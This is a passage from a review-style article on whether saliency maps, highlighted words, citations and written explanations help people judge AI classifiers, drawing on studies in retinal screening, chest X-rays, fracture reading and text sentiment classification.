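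According to the trade publication Ophthalmology 360, readers detected 79% of cases of moderate or worse disease unaided, 88% with the grades and 89% with the heatmap added. In most cases, grades alone worked as well as grades with a heatmap. But the heatmap improved accuracy on eyes with diabetic retinopathy and reduced it on eyes without. An eye without retinopathy has the lowest severity grade, so readers can only err by grading it too high. The heatmaps therefore led them to overdiagnose these eyes.

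One possible reason is that the lesions of early retinopathy are tiny, so a reader who sees a bright spot on the map may look for a lesion there and find something ambiguous. Scaling each map to its own maximum could make this worse, because even a healthy eye's map would then have bright spots.

The effect was not clear with the BagNet's boxes. Accuracy on healthy eyes was 2.5 points lower with boxes than with the answer alone, a difference well within chance. Djoumessi and colleagues had warned participants that some boxes might contain healthy tissue, and the warning may have helped.

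### When the advice is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image-based explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased classifier. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the trial ran in 13 US states and randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The clinicians, who included hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

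Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a standard classifier's predictions and explanations than they were unaided. This gain includes any benefit from the predictions themselves, so it does not measure the effect of the explanations. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that the explanations did not reduce the harm. This is some of the strongest evidence against relying on maps as a safeguard, because the trial was large and randomised and compared biased predictions with and without explanations.

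Six studies in the 2026 review tested whether explanations protect clinicians against wrong predictions, and two found that they did. One of those two presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar cases, instead of an ordinary heatmap. Among the other four, one found that explanations raised clinicians' confidence in both right and wrong predictions. In another, ten clinicians followed the classifier 86% of the time. The review is inconsistent about whether this figure covers only deliberately misclassified cases or predictions in general. If it covers predictions in general, it is much less alarming.

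Ud Din and colleagues also cite two experiments from outside their main collection. In 2023, Rezazade Mehrizi and co-workers collected 2,760 decisions about mammograms from 92 radiologists. Heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical details. In 2024, Nagendran and co-workers tracked physicians' eyes and found that they looked at explanations no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, so the explanations were unlikely to alert them to unsafe advice.

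### The map before the answer

In most experiments, people see the classifier's answer before the map or together with it. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed the map first. They asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. Participants judged each image first unaided and then with a heatmap. After seeing all the images from an examination, they received the classifier's written answer and its confidence. The classifier, a ResNet-152, was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

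| Average accuracy | Unaided | After the heatmap | After the written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, classifier right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Everyone, classifier wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Students, abnormality present | 63.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| Qualified radiographers, abnormality present | 68.4% | 64.5% | 84.8% |

For examinations with an abnormality, the paper reports a significant fall in correct answers from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap, then a rise to 72.4% after the written answer. These figures are averages of the student and radiographer percentages, with both groups counted equally. The paper's figures for all participants together show a smaller fall, from 62.7% to 58.5%. The table of raw counts can't resolve the difference because it is inconsistent. After the heatmap, it lists 98 correct answers from students and 74 from radiographers, which add up to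 172, but gives the total as 186.

The fall may have happened partly because participants saw a highlighted area before they knew whether the classifier had answered "normal" or "abnormal", so they had to guess what the highlight meant. The later rise is hard to attribute to the written answer alone, since participants saw all the images again before they received it. They had also judged the heatmaps one image at a time, but the correct diagnosis applied to the whole examination, and an abnormality may not be visible from every angle.

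Viewing conditions were also poor, with about 43% of participants using a mobile phone and only 3% using a diagnostic workstation. Unaided accuracy was 52% on a question with two possible answers, which suggests that many participants were close to guessing. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a radiographer would do at work.

The comparison between students and qualified radiographers is more useful, since both groups worked under similar conditions. Students said they had changed their minds after 23.5% of heatmaps, compared with 14.3% for radiographers. When the classifier was wrong, accuracy over the whole procedure fell by 9.6 points for students and 4.3 for radiographers. Less experienced readers may want help the most, but they also seem to be the most easily misled. Trust fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 in both groups, a sensible reaction to a classifier with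 57% accuracy.

### A bright spot needs a name

To check a classifier's answer, a clinician has to recognise what the map highlights. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, studied this with 36 radiologists and 20 images from lung scans. An occlusion map highlighted the regions that mattered most to a classifier looking for cancer. The radiologists described those regions in the terms they would use in a report.

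The radiologists marked 41 separate areas but agreed on the basic label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only five. Agreement was almost perfect for a few normal structures, such as blood vessels. They may have found the task harder than their everyday work because the software showed them a selected slice of each scan. A vessel seen end-on can look like a nodule in one slice, and radiologists normally scroll through the neighbouring slices to tell them apart.

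The set included three benign cases that the classifier had mistaken for cancer. Most of the radiologists called the highlighted areas nodules, and they used several terms associated with cancer more often than they did for benign cases the classifier had got right. So highlighting the areas did not help them rule out the false alarms. Features that also look suspicious to a radiologist had probably misled the classifier. Gandomkar and colleagues conclude that a map may need to come with a description of what it highlights.

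The neurosurgeons had a similar complaint. Their maps often highlighted only part of a tumour's edge, along with patches outside the tumour, without explaining either. One surgeon wondered whether a highlighted patch was dead tissue at the centre of the tumour, but rejected the idea because a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere was not highlighted. The surgeon concluded, "I don't know, it's just confusing."

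### Poor maps, untrained readers or the wrong task?

Some of these experiments may have used bad maps. In 2024, Gulum and co-workers asked ten radiologists to rate maps of prostate scans, and the radiologists rated them poorly, mainly because the highlights were in the wrong places. But the neurosurgery researchers had compared 16 methods and chosen SmoothGrad because its maps were the most faithful to their classifier. The surgeons still rated the maps' agreement with their own judgement at only 6.1 out of 10 on average. A more faithful method might not have raised that rating, since the classifier may have relied on those scattered patches.

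Faulty software also can't easily explain the mammogram experiment's results, because the researchers designed the heatmaps by hand. The BagNet's maps located lesions unusually well, yet readers were barely more accurate with them overall. Better maps might help in particular cases, but a well-placed highlight can still support a wrong diagnosis.

Clinicians may also need training to use maps, but nobody has tested this properly. The neurosurgery researchers suggest tutorials, and Carlile and colleagues gave their physicians very little instruction. Three of the readers in the retinal study presumably understood the boxes well, since they co-wrote the paper, but it doesn't report their results separately. According to Ud Din and colleagues, no study in their review examined whether clinicians learn over time when to rely on a classifier with explanations.

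The most convincing objection, which also applies to everyday images, is that some of the tasks didn't require help with location. A brain tumour is usually easy to find on a scan but hard to grade. A tiny bulge in a retinal blood vessel is easy to overlook but easier to recognise once someone points to it, so a map could be more useful there. The retinal results fit this explanation, because the boxes sped up reading and the largest gain in accuracy was on mild disease, though that gain could be due to chance.

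Even in such a task, the classifier has to point to the right places. Sayres and colleagues also studied diabetic retinopathy, and their heatmaps made readers less accurate on eyes without the disease. Location should also matter for fractures, but the radiographers' classifier was wrong on nine of 21 examinations. A fair test would use a classifier with realistic accuracy on small, easily missed lesions and include enough healthy patients to measure false alarms.

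### Should rules require explanations?

Ud Din and colleagues write that regulatory frameworks increasingly require medical AI to be explainable as a safety measure, though the paper doesn't name a rule that specifically requires heatmaps. They argue that such requirements assume any explanation makes a system safer, and that the evidence does not support this assumption. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues supports their argument, because a biased classifier still misled clinicians who were given explanations.

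A map may help a developer find a fault before the product reaches a hospital, even if it doesn't help doctors in the clinic, so this is not an argument for hiding how a classifier works. But a manufacturer who claims that a map makes diagnosis safer should have to show that clinicians who see the map reject more of the classifier's wrong answers than clinicians who see only the answers.

Ud Din and colleagues suggest matching the evidence to the stage of development. Opinion surveys may be enough while developers are working out what clinicians need. They recommend controlled studies of diagnostic accuracy before a product reaches patients, and trials in real clinical settings for regulatory approval. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether patient outcomes improved.

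Clinicians may get more from information about a classifier's performance than from a map. In the neurosurgery study, average trust rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when surgeons saw how accurate the classifier had been on test scans, and was 6.6 after they worked through the 25 scans with its answers and maps. Accuracy figures can't show a surgeon that the answer for a particular patient is wrong, but the maps rarely did so in this experiment either.

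## How do pixel maps compare with highlighted words in text?

A classifier that tells wolves from huskies in photographs might learn to answer "wolf" when there is snow, and so might one that works from written captions. The map of the photograph would then highlight a white patch behind the animal, and the map of the caption would highlight the word "snow". The same methods can produce both maps. Gradients, LIME and Shapley values work on text too, and occlusion becomes deleting one word at a time. But the person looking at the caption learns more, because a highlighted word has a meaning of its own.

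### What a word tells the viewer

The white patch is bright, smooth and free of grass. The classifier may have relied on any of these properties, and the map doesn't show which. The word "snow" is much less ambiguous. A developer can quote it, search the training captions for it and count how often it occurs with each animal. Adding up its attributions over a thousand captions would give a fair idea of how the classifier treats the word. Adding up the attributions for one pixel position would reveal little, since that position falls on fur in one photograph and on sky in the next.

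Text is also already divided into words, so LIME doesn't have to segment it as it does an image. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, attribute part of LIME's poor results on images to segmentation, and call words a natural unit of meaning. Even on text, though, LIME produced different explanations when they ran it twice on the same input.

Words are a less natural unit for a language model, which often splits them into pieces called tokens. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had to combine the scores of each word's tokens to colour whole words in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*. They also averaged each punctuation mark's score with that of the nearest word.

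A viewer who can read a highlighted word may still not know how it affected the classifier's decision. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) describes a film review that a classifier wrongly labelled positive. The ten most important words included "hair", "unhappy", "quentin" and "clint". The classifier associated "quentin" and "clint" with praise because of the particular reviews in its training data. Most people who saw the highlights guessed the classifier's label wrongly, because the highlights didn't show whether the names counted towards a positive or a negative label.

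Text highlights share some limits with pixel maps. They can't mark a missing word, and they can't clearly show a property of the whole text, such as sarcasm.

### "Not bad"

Combinations cause as much trouble in text as in images. Suppose two classifiers give these scores for positive sentiment, depending on which words are present:

| Words present | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
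| "not" | −1 | 1 |
| "bad" | −2 | 0 |
| "not bad" | 1 | 1 |

Classifier A scores "not" and "bad" as negative on their own, but scores the phrase "not bad" as mildly positive. Classifier B has learned to score "not" as positive and gives "bad" no weight. Both give "not bad" a score of 1.

Deleting "not" from the phrase lowers A's score from 1 to −2, so the word's attribution is 3. The Shapley value averages what "not" adds when it comes first (−1) and when it comes second (3), which is 1. The other attributions follow in the same way:

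| Attribution | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A, deletion | 3 | 2 |
| Classifier B, deletion | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier A, Shapley | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier B, Shapley | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley maps of the two classifiers are identical. Both leave "bad" uncoloured, even though in A the word greatly lowers the score when it stands alone and greatly raises it after "not". Deletion distinguishes the two classifiers, but it colours "bad" as a positive word in A, which would puzzle most readers. Readers who know English will probably assume that the classifier treats "not" as negating "bad", which is true of A but not of B.

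The missing information is the interaction, the part of the score that neither word accounts for by itself:

S("not bad") − S("not") − S("bad") + S(neither).

This is 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4 for A and 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 for B. A review of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words, so no colouring of single words could show them all. Colouring "not bad" as one phrase would not distinguish the classifiers either, because the phrase adds 1 in both.

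Text does make the combination easy to check. A viewer can type "bad" by itself and run the classifier, which returns −2 for A and 0 for B. Removing one object from a photograph takes more skill and leaves a hole to fill. Deleting words can cause a similar problem, since the remaining text may be ungrammatical. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes experiments in which Feng and co-workers removed words from a text step by step. A surprisingly small part of the text could appear to be the evidence for the network's answer, which suggested that the networks reacted oddly to badly structured text.

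### Long words look important

Even when the attributions are right, people may misread the colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences each, with every word shaded a random strength of red. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Because the shades were random, a word's length and meaning should not have affected its rating if people had read only the colours.

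Colour strength had by far the largest effect, roughly ten times that of word length on the statistical model's scale. But among words of the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that a long word looks more important because it fills a bigger coloured box. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose gradually over the session.

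Emotionally strong words also got higher ratings than mild ones highlighted in the same shade. People seem to have based their ratings partly on what they would have relied on themselves, much as the projection theory describes for photographs. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they could not see why a full stop would matter.

Participants also judged each word relative to the others in its sentence. Schuff and colleagues count this as a distortion, but it can be sensible because software often scales each map to its own maximum.

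The researchers repeated the study twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and real attributions from Integrated Gradients. Of these irrelevant properties, only word length affected ratings in all three studies.

The last study also tested two remedies. One replaced the shading with a bar for each word. The other used the earlier ratings to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened their colours to correct for this. Bars removed the effect of word length. Corrected colours removed the upward drift over the session, but this is less impressive because drift was not a significant effect of ordinary shading in that study. They also introduced a different word-length bias. Most of the other distortions remained with both remedies.

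Large regions of a photograph probably pose the same risk as long words. Bars would be harder to use with photographs, since someone would first have to divide each photograph into named regions.

Neighbouring words also distort how important a word seems to readers. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, collected ratings from 100 people on sentences from Wikipedia. When the shades were random, a strongly coloured "New" tended to make "York" seem more important, because the two form a phrase. A strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. When the shades showed SHAP attributions, the pattern changed, and the influence within a phrase came from the word on the right.

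Jacovi and colleagues question whether software should keep showing importance word by word. Their study did not test negation, but it suggests that in a phrase like "not bad", the shade of "not" may affect how much a viewer thinks "bad" counted. That impression would come from the layout of the colours and could be wrong about the classifier.

### Predicting a text classifier

Despite these distortions, people can learn a good deal about a classifier's answer from highlighted words. Nguyen's paper opens with a review by someone who calls Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive but is disappointed by the film. A neural network labelled the review positive, and the highlights included "funniest" and "hilarious". A reader can see that the network probably mistook praise for the actor as praise for the film. Evidence maps of photographs have rarely made an error so easy to understand.

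To test such highlights, Nguyen asked online workers to guess a small neural network's answers about film reviews (positive or negative) and newsgroup posts (Christianity or atheism). Each text had 10 or 20 highlighted words. The table gives the share of correct guesses with 10 words, averaged over the network's two possible answers:

| Words chosen by | Films, network right | Films, network wrong | Posts, network right | Posts, network wrong |
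|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 56.8% | 46.8% | 66.0% | 50.9% |
| LIME (5,000 samples) | 89.8% | 80.0% | 78.6% | 66.8% |
| Deletion | 92.4% | 81.3% | 72.6% | 74.1% |
| Gradient | 90.6% | 77.4% | 77.2% | 76.9% |

People shown real highlights predicted most of the network's errors, which image maps have seldom helped people do. The quality of the highlights also mattered. When Nguyen replaced eight of the ten gradient words in film reviews with random ones, correct guesses fell from 90.6% to 68.8% on reviews the network classified correctly and from 77.4% to 57.8% on those it got wrong.

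The comparison with random highlights probably exaggerates the benefit for reviews the network classified correctly. Someone who ignored the highlights and named each review's sentiment should score far above 56.8% on these reviews, so random highlights must have misled people or kept them from reading. This objection doesn't apply to the network's errors, because naming the true sentiment would always give the wrong guess.

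Highlights helped less with the newsgroup posts, where the evidence was more spread out. On average, the network's answer changed after the most important 6% of words were deleted from a film review, compared with 27% from a post. The important words could also be hard to interpret. In one e-mail from the atheism newsgroup, they included "thanks", "seminary" and "proofs", all more common in the Christianity newsgroup. The network answered "Christianity", but people guessed "atheism". Nguyen suggests also showing how often each word occurs in the two classes, which is possible only because words can be counted.

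Automated scores were a better guide with text than in the image experiments. For film reviews, explanations that did well on a deletion test also tended to help people guess, though the correlations were modest (0.15 to 0.37). For posts that the network correctly assigned to one of the two newsgroups, explanations that scored better tended to help people less.

All of these highlights appeared on the texts that people were judging, so they could reveal the classifier's answer. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) also points out this risk.

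When researchers removed the highlights from the test texts, most of the benefit disappeared. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), 30 online workers studied 40 film reviews with highlights and then predicted a model's answers to 20 new reviews without highlights. They were right 68% of the time after studying LIME highlights, 69% after highlights based on attention weights and 75% after random ones. These differences were not significant, but with ten people in each group, only a large difference would have reached significance.

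*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared five kinds of explanation for models of text and of tabular data. LIME clearly helped people predict the outputs of the tabular model, but not those of the text model. People's ratings of the explanations were not a reliable guide to which ones would help.

People can often use highlighted words to work out a classifier's answer for one text, but they have not shown that they learn a general rule from them. Image maps have helped people learn the rule better in at least one case, a classifier that recognised wolves by their background. That classifier followed a single simple rule, though, while a sentiment classifier may draw on thousands of words.

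### Spotting wrong answers

Pafla and colleagues tested whether highlights help people decide if an answer is right. Each of their 136 participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, from BERT, a language model that finds the answer to a question in a short passage. Some participants saw highlights on the passage, made by Integrated Gradients, by a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), or by people explaining their own answers. For the two automatic methods, the display highlighted only the 15 highest-scoring words.

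| Highlights on the passage | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2% |
| The answer itself | 71.7% |
| Made by people | 71.9% |
| LRP | 72.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.8% |

The differences were not significant (p = 0.28), and each group had only 15 or 16 people. Participants rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than those from Integrated Gradients, but they did no better with the human highlights. Across all groups, including some with written explanations, people accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones.

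People who trusted the AI more did worse (a correlation of −0.38). Pafla and colleagues suspect that the unconvincing highlights from Integrated Gradients made people check the passage more carefully, which fits the extra time they took. Distrust helped partly because half the AI's answers were wrong.

A highlight that supports a wrong answer may help explain the error but also make the answer more persuasive. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) trained a network to give weight to the sentences that people had marked as reasons in film reviews. On 166 correctly classified reviews, judges preferred its highlighted sentences 43% of the time, preferred those of an ordinary attention network 20% of the time, and otherwise called them equal. On reviews that both networks misclassified, the preferred network tended to highlight sentences that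 supported its mistake. The ordinary network more often highlighted sentences that supported the correct answer, which might have warned a reader. The sample was small, and the judges never saw the misclassified reviews.

The wider literature shows no clear advantage for text over images in decisions. In a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found no significant benefit from adding explanations to an AI's answer. According to the summary of that analysis in *Explain To Decide* (2023), explanations worked better with text than with tabular data. Because that comparison was with tables, it is not evidence that explanations work better with text than with images.

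### Studies that used both images and text

Jeyakumar and colleagues gathered 4,970 choices from 455 online participants. Each question showed an input, the network's answer and two explanations, and participants picked the better explanation. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won:

| Explanation | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% |
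| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% |
| Plain gradient map | 39.4% | not tested |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | not tested |
| Similar training examples | 89.6% | 43.7% |

For images, participants overwhelmingly preferred training examples to any kind of map, including those from Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. For text, they preferred LIME's highlighted words to the examples but liked Anchor's less. Anchor marks a part of the input that is enough by itself to produce the model's answer in most cases.

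Nobody in the study compared highlighted words with highlighted pixels, so the table doesn't show that words are better, even though LIME's share was 70% for text and 48% for images. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average in each column has to be about 50%, and a method's share depends on its rivals. In the image column, one very popular rival, which showed the nearest training examples, lowered the other methods' shares. It did much worse in text, where Jeyakumar and colleagues found that those examples could look unrelated to the input.

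The materials also differed, since the images were tiny photographs from ten classes and the texts were tweets that were either positive or negative. LIME's display for text also showed the predicted sentiment with probabilities, so people may have liked that information as well as the highlighting. The study measured only preference. People preferred similar examples in nearly 90% of its image comparisons, but in the dog-breed experiment, people shown such examples judged labels less accurately than people shown no explanation.

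In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021), ten annotators marked the most representative regions in each of 1,100 photographs and the most relevant words in each of 400 film reviews and newsgroup posts. Combining the ten sets of marks gives a graded map of what people consider important, which researchers can compare with a classifier's map.

The researchers trimmed the annotators' image marks to the outline of the object to remove the effects of unsteady hands, but left the text marks as they were. As a result, an image map that highlights the rails under a train always counts as wrong, even if some annotators had marked the rails.

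Only the photographs were used in a test with viewers, in which 200 people rated Grad-CAM maps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. Their ratings correlated moderately with the human-marked regions (0.43) and less with plain outlines of the animals (0.27). Viewers marked maps down more for missing part of the animal than for spilling into the background, which fits the finding that people more readily accept maps that are too large. These results concern plausibility, and Mohseni and colleagues state that their marks do not measure how well a map matches what the classifier used.

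*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that used photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the system's conclusion from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the system's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Disagreement did not change their decisions. Agreement was no reason for extra trust, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed.

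The experiment used no pixel maps or highlighted words, so it can't show which works better. But it raises a concern about showing both together, because a map and a highlighted word that point to the same thing may persuade people in the same way.

Separate studies of images and text are also hard to compare because their tasks differed. The text experiments mostly used two classes and tasks that a few words can settle, and laypeople know the words of their own language well. Many image experiments used dozens or hundreds of classes, some of which participants could not tell apart. Nguyen expects word highlights to do worse when single words are not predictive. A fairer test would train one classifier on photographs and another on captions to use the same shortcut, such as treating snow as a sign of wolves, and then ask the same people to predict the outputs of both.

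### Highlights in language-model answers

Attribution identifies the input that influenced an answer, but the highlights and citations that language models now often produce may instead mark text that supports it. A passage supports an answer if a reader can use it to confirm that the answer is true, and it influenced the answer if the model would have responded differently without it. If a model says that the capital of France is Paris and cites an encyclopedia entry, the entry supports the answer, but the model would very likely have said "Paris" without it.

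In *HoT* (2025), the model marks support for its answer by tagging facts in the question and highlighting the places in its reasoning that refer to them. When 63 students each checked ten answers to arithmetic or reading problems, the highlights cut the time per answer by nearly 25%. They also tended to make people believe an answer was correct. *HoT* cites earlier work by Ramírez and co-workers in which good highlights saved time on text classification, but bad ones made people less accurate.

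Retrieved passages also show what supports an answer, and they have helped people check answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people AI-generated answers with known errors and one of three aids: the full source document, passages found by a search tool, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with passages worked faster than those with the full document and did about as well. Those with the model's explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate.

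Sources help only if people look at them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants' click rate on sources was 63.8% in a study where they thought aloud, but 25.8% in an online experiment.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested whether putting a language model's attributions, which are meant to show what influenced its answer, into words made its answers to altered questions easier to predict. Some explanations named the sentence with the highest score, for example, and others named the highest-scoring single words. Naming a whole sentence helped most. Naming single words made almost no difference or made predictions worse, apparently because the words lacked context. Rewriting the evidence in more fluent prose added very little. Another language model made the predictions in place of people, so human readers may respond differently.

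## Do sentences, concepts or examples help more than a map alone?

A map shows where a classifier found its evidence but not what it found there. Researchers have tried to fill this gap with written sentences, names or sample pictures for the highlighted regions, and several maps instead of one. These additions differ in how closely they are tied to the classifier's decision, and sentences are usually the least closely tied.

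### Where the sentence comes from

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) built a system that explains its answers about chest X-rays in words. A DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, names a finding such as pneumonia. A text generator then uses that answer and the network's image features to write a sentence to go with it. The researchers trained the generator on sentences from radiologists' reports, so it learned what radiologists write about pneumonia.

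Software calculates an attribution from the classifier's own score, however crudely, but the sentence generator was not trained to report what produced that score. Radiologists don't diagnose pneumonia from a hospital tag, so if the DenseNet had relied on one in the corner of the X-ray, the sentence would probably still have mentioned cloudy patches in the lung.

Vision-language models, which produce the answer and the explanation with the same network, have a similar problem. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), when the lesion in an image of a melanoma was hidden, the model still tended to give a generic explanation, for a different skin cancer. Asking the model to describe the image before deciding did improve its accuracy. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) found that text dominated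 such models' decisions even when the image contained the evidence, and that irrelevant reports swayed them heavily.

Adding a heatmap to the sentence doesn't solve this, because the heatmap may also be wrong. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026, *Attention Without Grounding*) measured how much covering each patch of a chest X-ray changed a model's answer, and compared that with the model's attention to the patch. For versions of MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, the correlations were slightly negative (−0.05 to −0.17), so patches with more attention tended to affect the answer slightly less. A third model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed the same test, so it was not impossibly strict.

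### Maps, sentences or both

Kayser and colleagues tested their explanations on 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the classifier's advice alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a sentence, or with both. The advice named one finding and was right 70% of the time. Participants rated the finding as "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present".

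The order of the conditions was random. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI, although all the advice came from the same DenseNet.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, but people shown only sentences relied too much on the advice. When the advice was wrong, they were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people shown only maps and 7.3 points less accurate than people shown both. They agreed with the advice 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other types of explanation.

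Participants still liked the sentences:

| Shown with the advice | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first by | Time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.98 | 14.4% | 36.0 s |
| Map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 39.6 s |
| Sentence | 1.85 | 38.9% | 42.8 s |
| Map and sentence | 2.05 | 40.0% | 43.1 s |

They also guessed that the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with sentences, when the two were equally accurate.

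### True statements for a wrong diagnosis

Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. For wrong advice, they judged whether the explanation pointed to findings in the X-ray that would be relevant to the suggested diagnosis. These ratings therefore don't measure faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating, which gave four cases:

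| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
|---|---|---|
| Less correct explanation | Revealing: the poor explanation exposes the error | Confusing: the poor explanation casts doubt on a good answer |
| More correct explanation | Misleading: the good explanation supports the error | Convincing: the good explanation supports a good answer |

In one case, the classifier wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the poor explanations helped clinicians notice the error. In another, it correctly suggested that the patient had inhaled food or fluid, but poor explanations made clinicians less accurate than they were with the advice alone.

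Wrong advice with a relatively correct explanation did the most harm when the explanation was a sentence. People were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than with wrong advice that had no explanation. This is probably because the same finding can fit several diagnoses, but a reader who checks the sentence and finds it true may feel that they have checked the diagnosis. Suppose cloudy patches appear in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 75% of patients with atelectasis. Confirming that the patches are there should multiply the odds of pneumonia over atelectasis by only 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, which moves an even chance to about 55%.

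This also limits automatic quality checks. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) notes that plausible written explanations have often led people to rely on wrong predictions, and proposes scoring explanations on qualities such as visual fidelity, or how well the text matches the image. A visual fidelity score could catch an invented finding, but it would miss a real finding cited for the wrong diagnosis.

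Poor maps seem to be better warnings than poor sentences. When participants correctly rejected the advice, they rated less correct maps as more useful, but they did not rate sentences this way. In the confusing case, people with sentences were 6.6 points more accurate than people with maps, apparently because a poor sentence did little to make them doubt the advice.

Maps and sentences together worked best in the revealing and convincing cases, where the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with the advice alone, 4.5 points higher than with maps alone and 7.1 points higher than with sentences alone. Another passage in the paper gives the first gain as 4.3 points, apparently for the same comparison. In the other two cases, accuracy with both fell by 3.9 points, which was not quite significant. Clinicians can't use the explanations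 only in the favourable cases, because they would first need to know whether the advice is right.

The study was well designed and its analysis was registered in advance, but it made many comparisons. Some effects were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests, although combining maps and sentences still helped in the two favourable cases. The four-case comparisons also involve somewhat different X-rays for each type of explanation, because the same X-ray could have a good sentence and a poor map.

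A written explanation can be tied more closely to the classifier if it comes from experiments on it. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts that make an image generator produce pictures the classifier scores highly for a given class. A vision-language model then uses captions of those pictures to write a report on what the classifier seems to rely on for that class. In a user study, 100 online workers judged how closely the generated pictures resembled heatmaps of real images. They did not use the reports to make decisions, so the study can't show whether the reports help.

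### Splitting one map into several concepts

Concept-labelled maps try to name the evidence while keeping its location. A concept here is a pattern that the network responds to, such as fur or a red spot. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network. If unit j has relevance R_j, and unit i in the layer below supplied z_ij of its total input z_j, then unit i receives

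R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j.

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) traces a classifier's score back to the pixels, but counts only the part that passes through one chosen channel, a set of units that detect the same pattern across the image. Suppose a "dog" score of 10 is split within a layer, with 6 points passing through one channel, 3 through another and 1 through the rest. CRP can map the 6 and the 3 separately, whereas an ordinary map combines all 10. To show what each channel detects, the software displays the relevant parts of other images in which that channel contributed most to a prediction.

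For a photograph of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted mainly the head. CRP separated a red spot and black eyes on the head from dots on the body, and the dots mattered most. The software supplied the sample pictures, but the researchers chose the names "red spot" and "dots".

A 2022 study tested Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) with two VGG-16 networks, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. For each explanation method, 25 online workers judged from the explanations whether the border had affected the prediction. Random guessing would be right half the time.

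| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with sample pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

This is a large gain over ordinary maps, but participants knew which fault to look for, so the test is weak evidence about whether they could find faults they didn't suspect. No group saw the sample pictures without the separate maps, so it's unclear which part helped. Participants rated CRP lowest for clarity. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, and did the worst.

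### Concepts that nobody chose in advance

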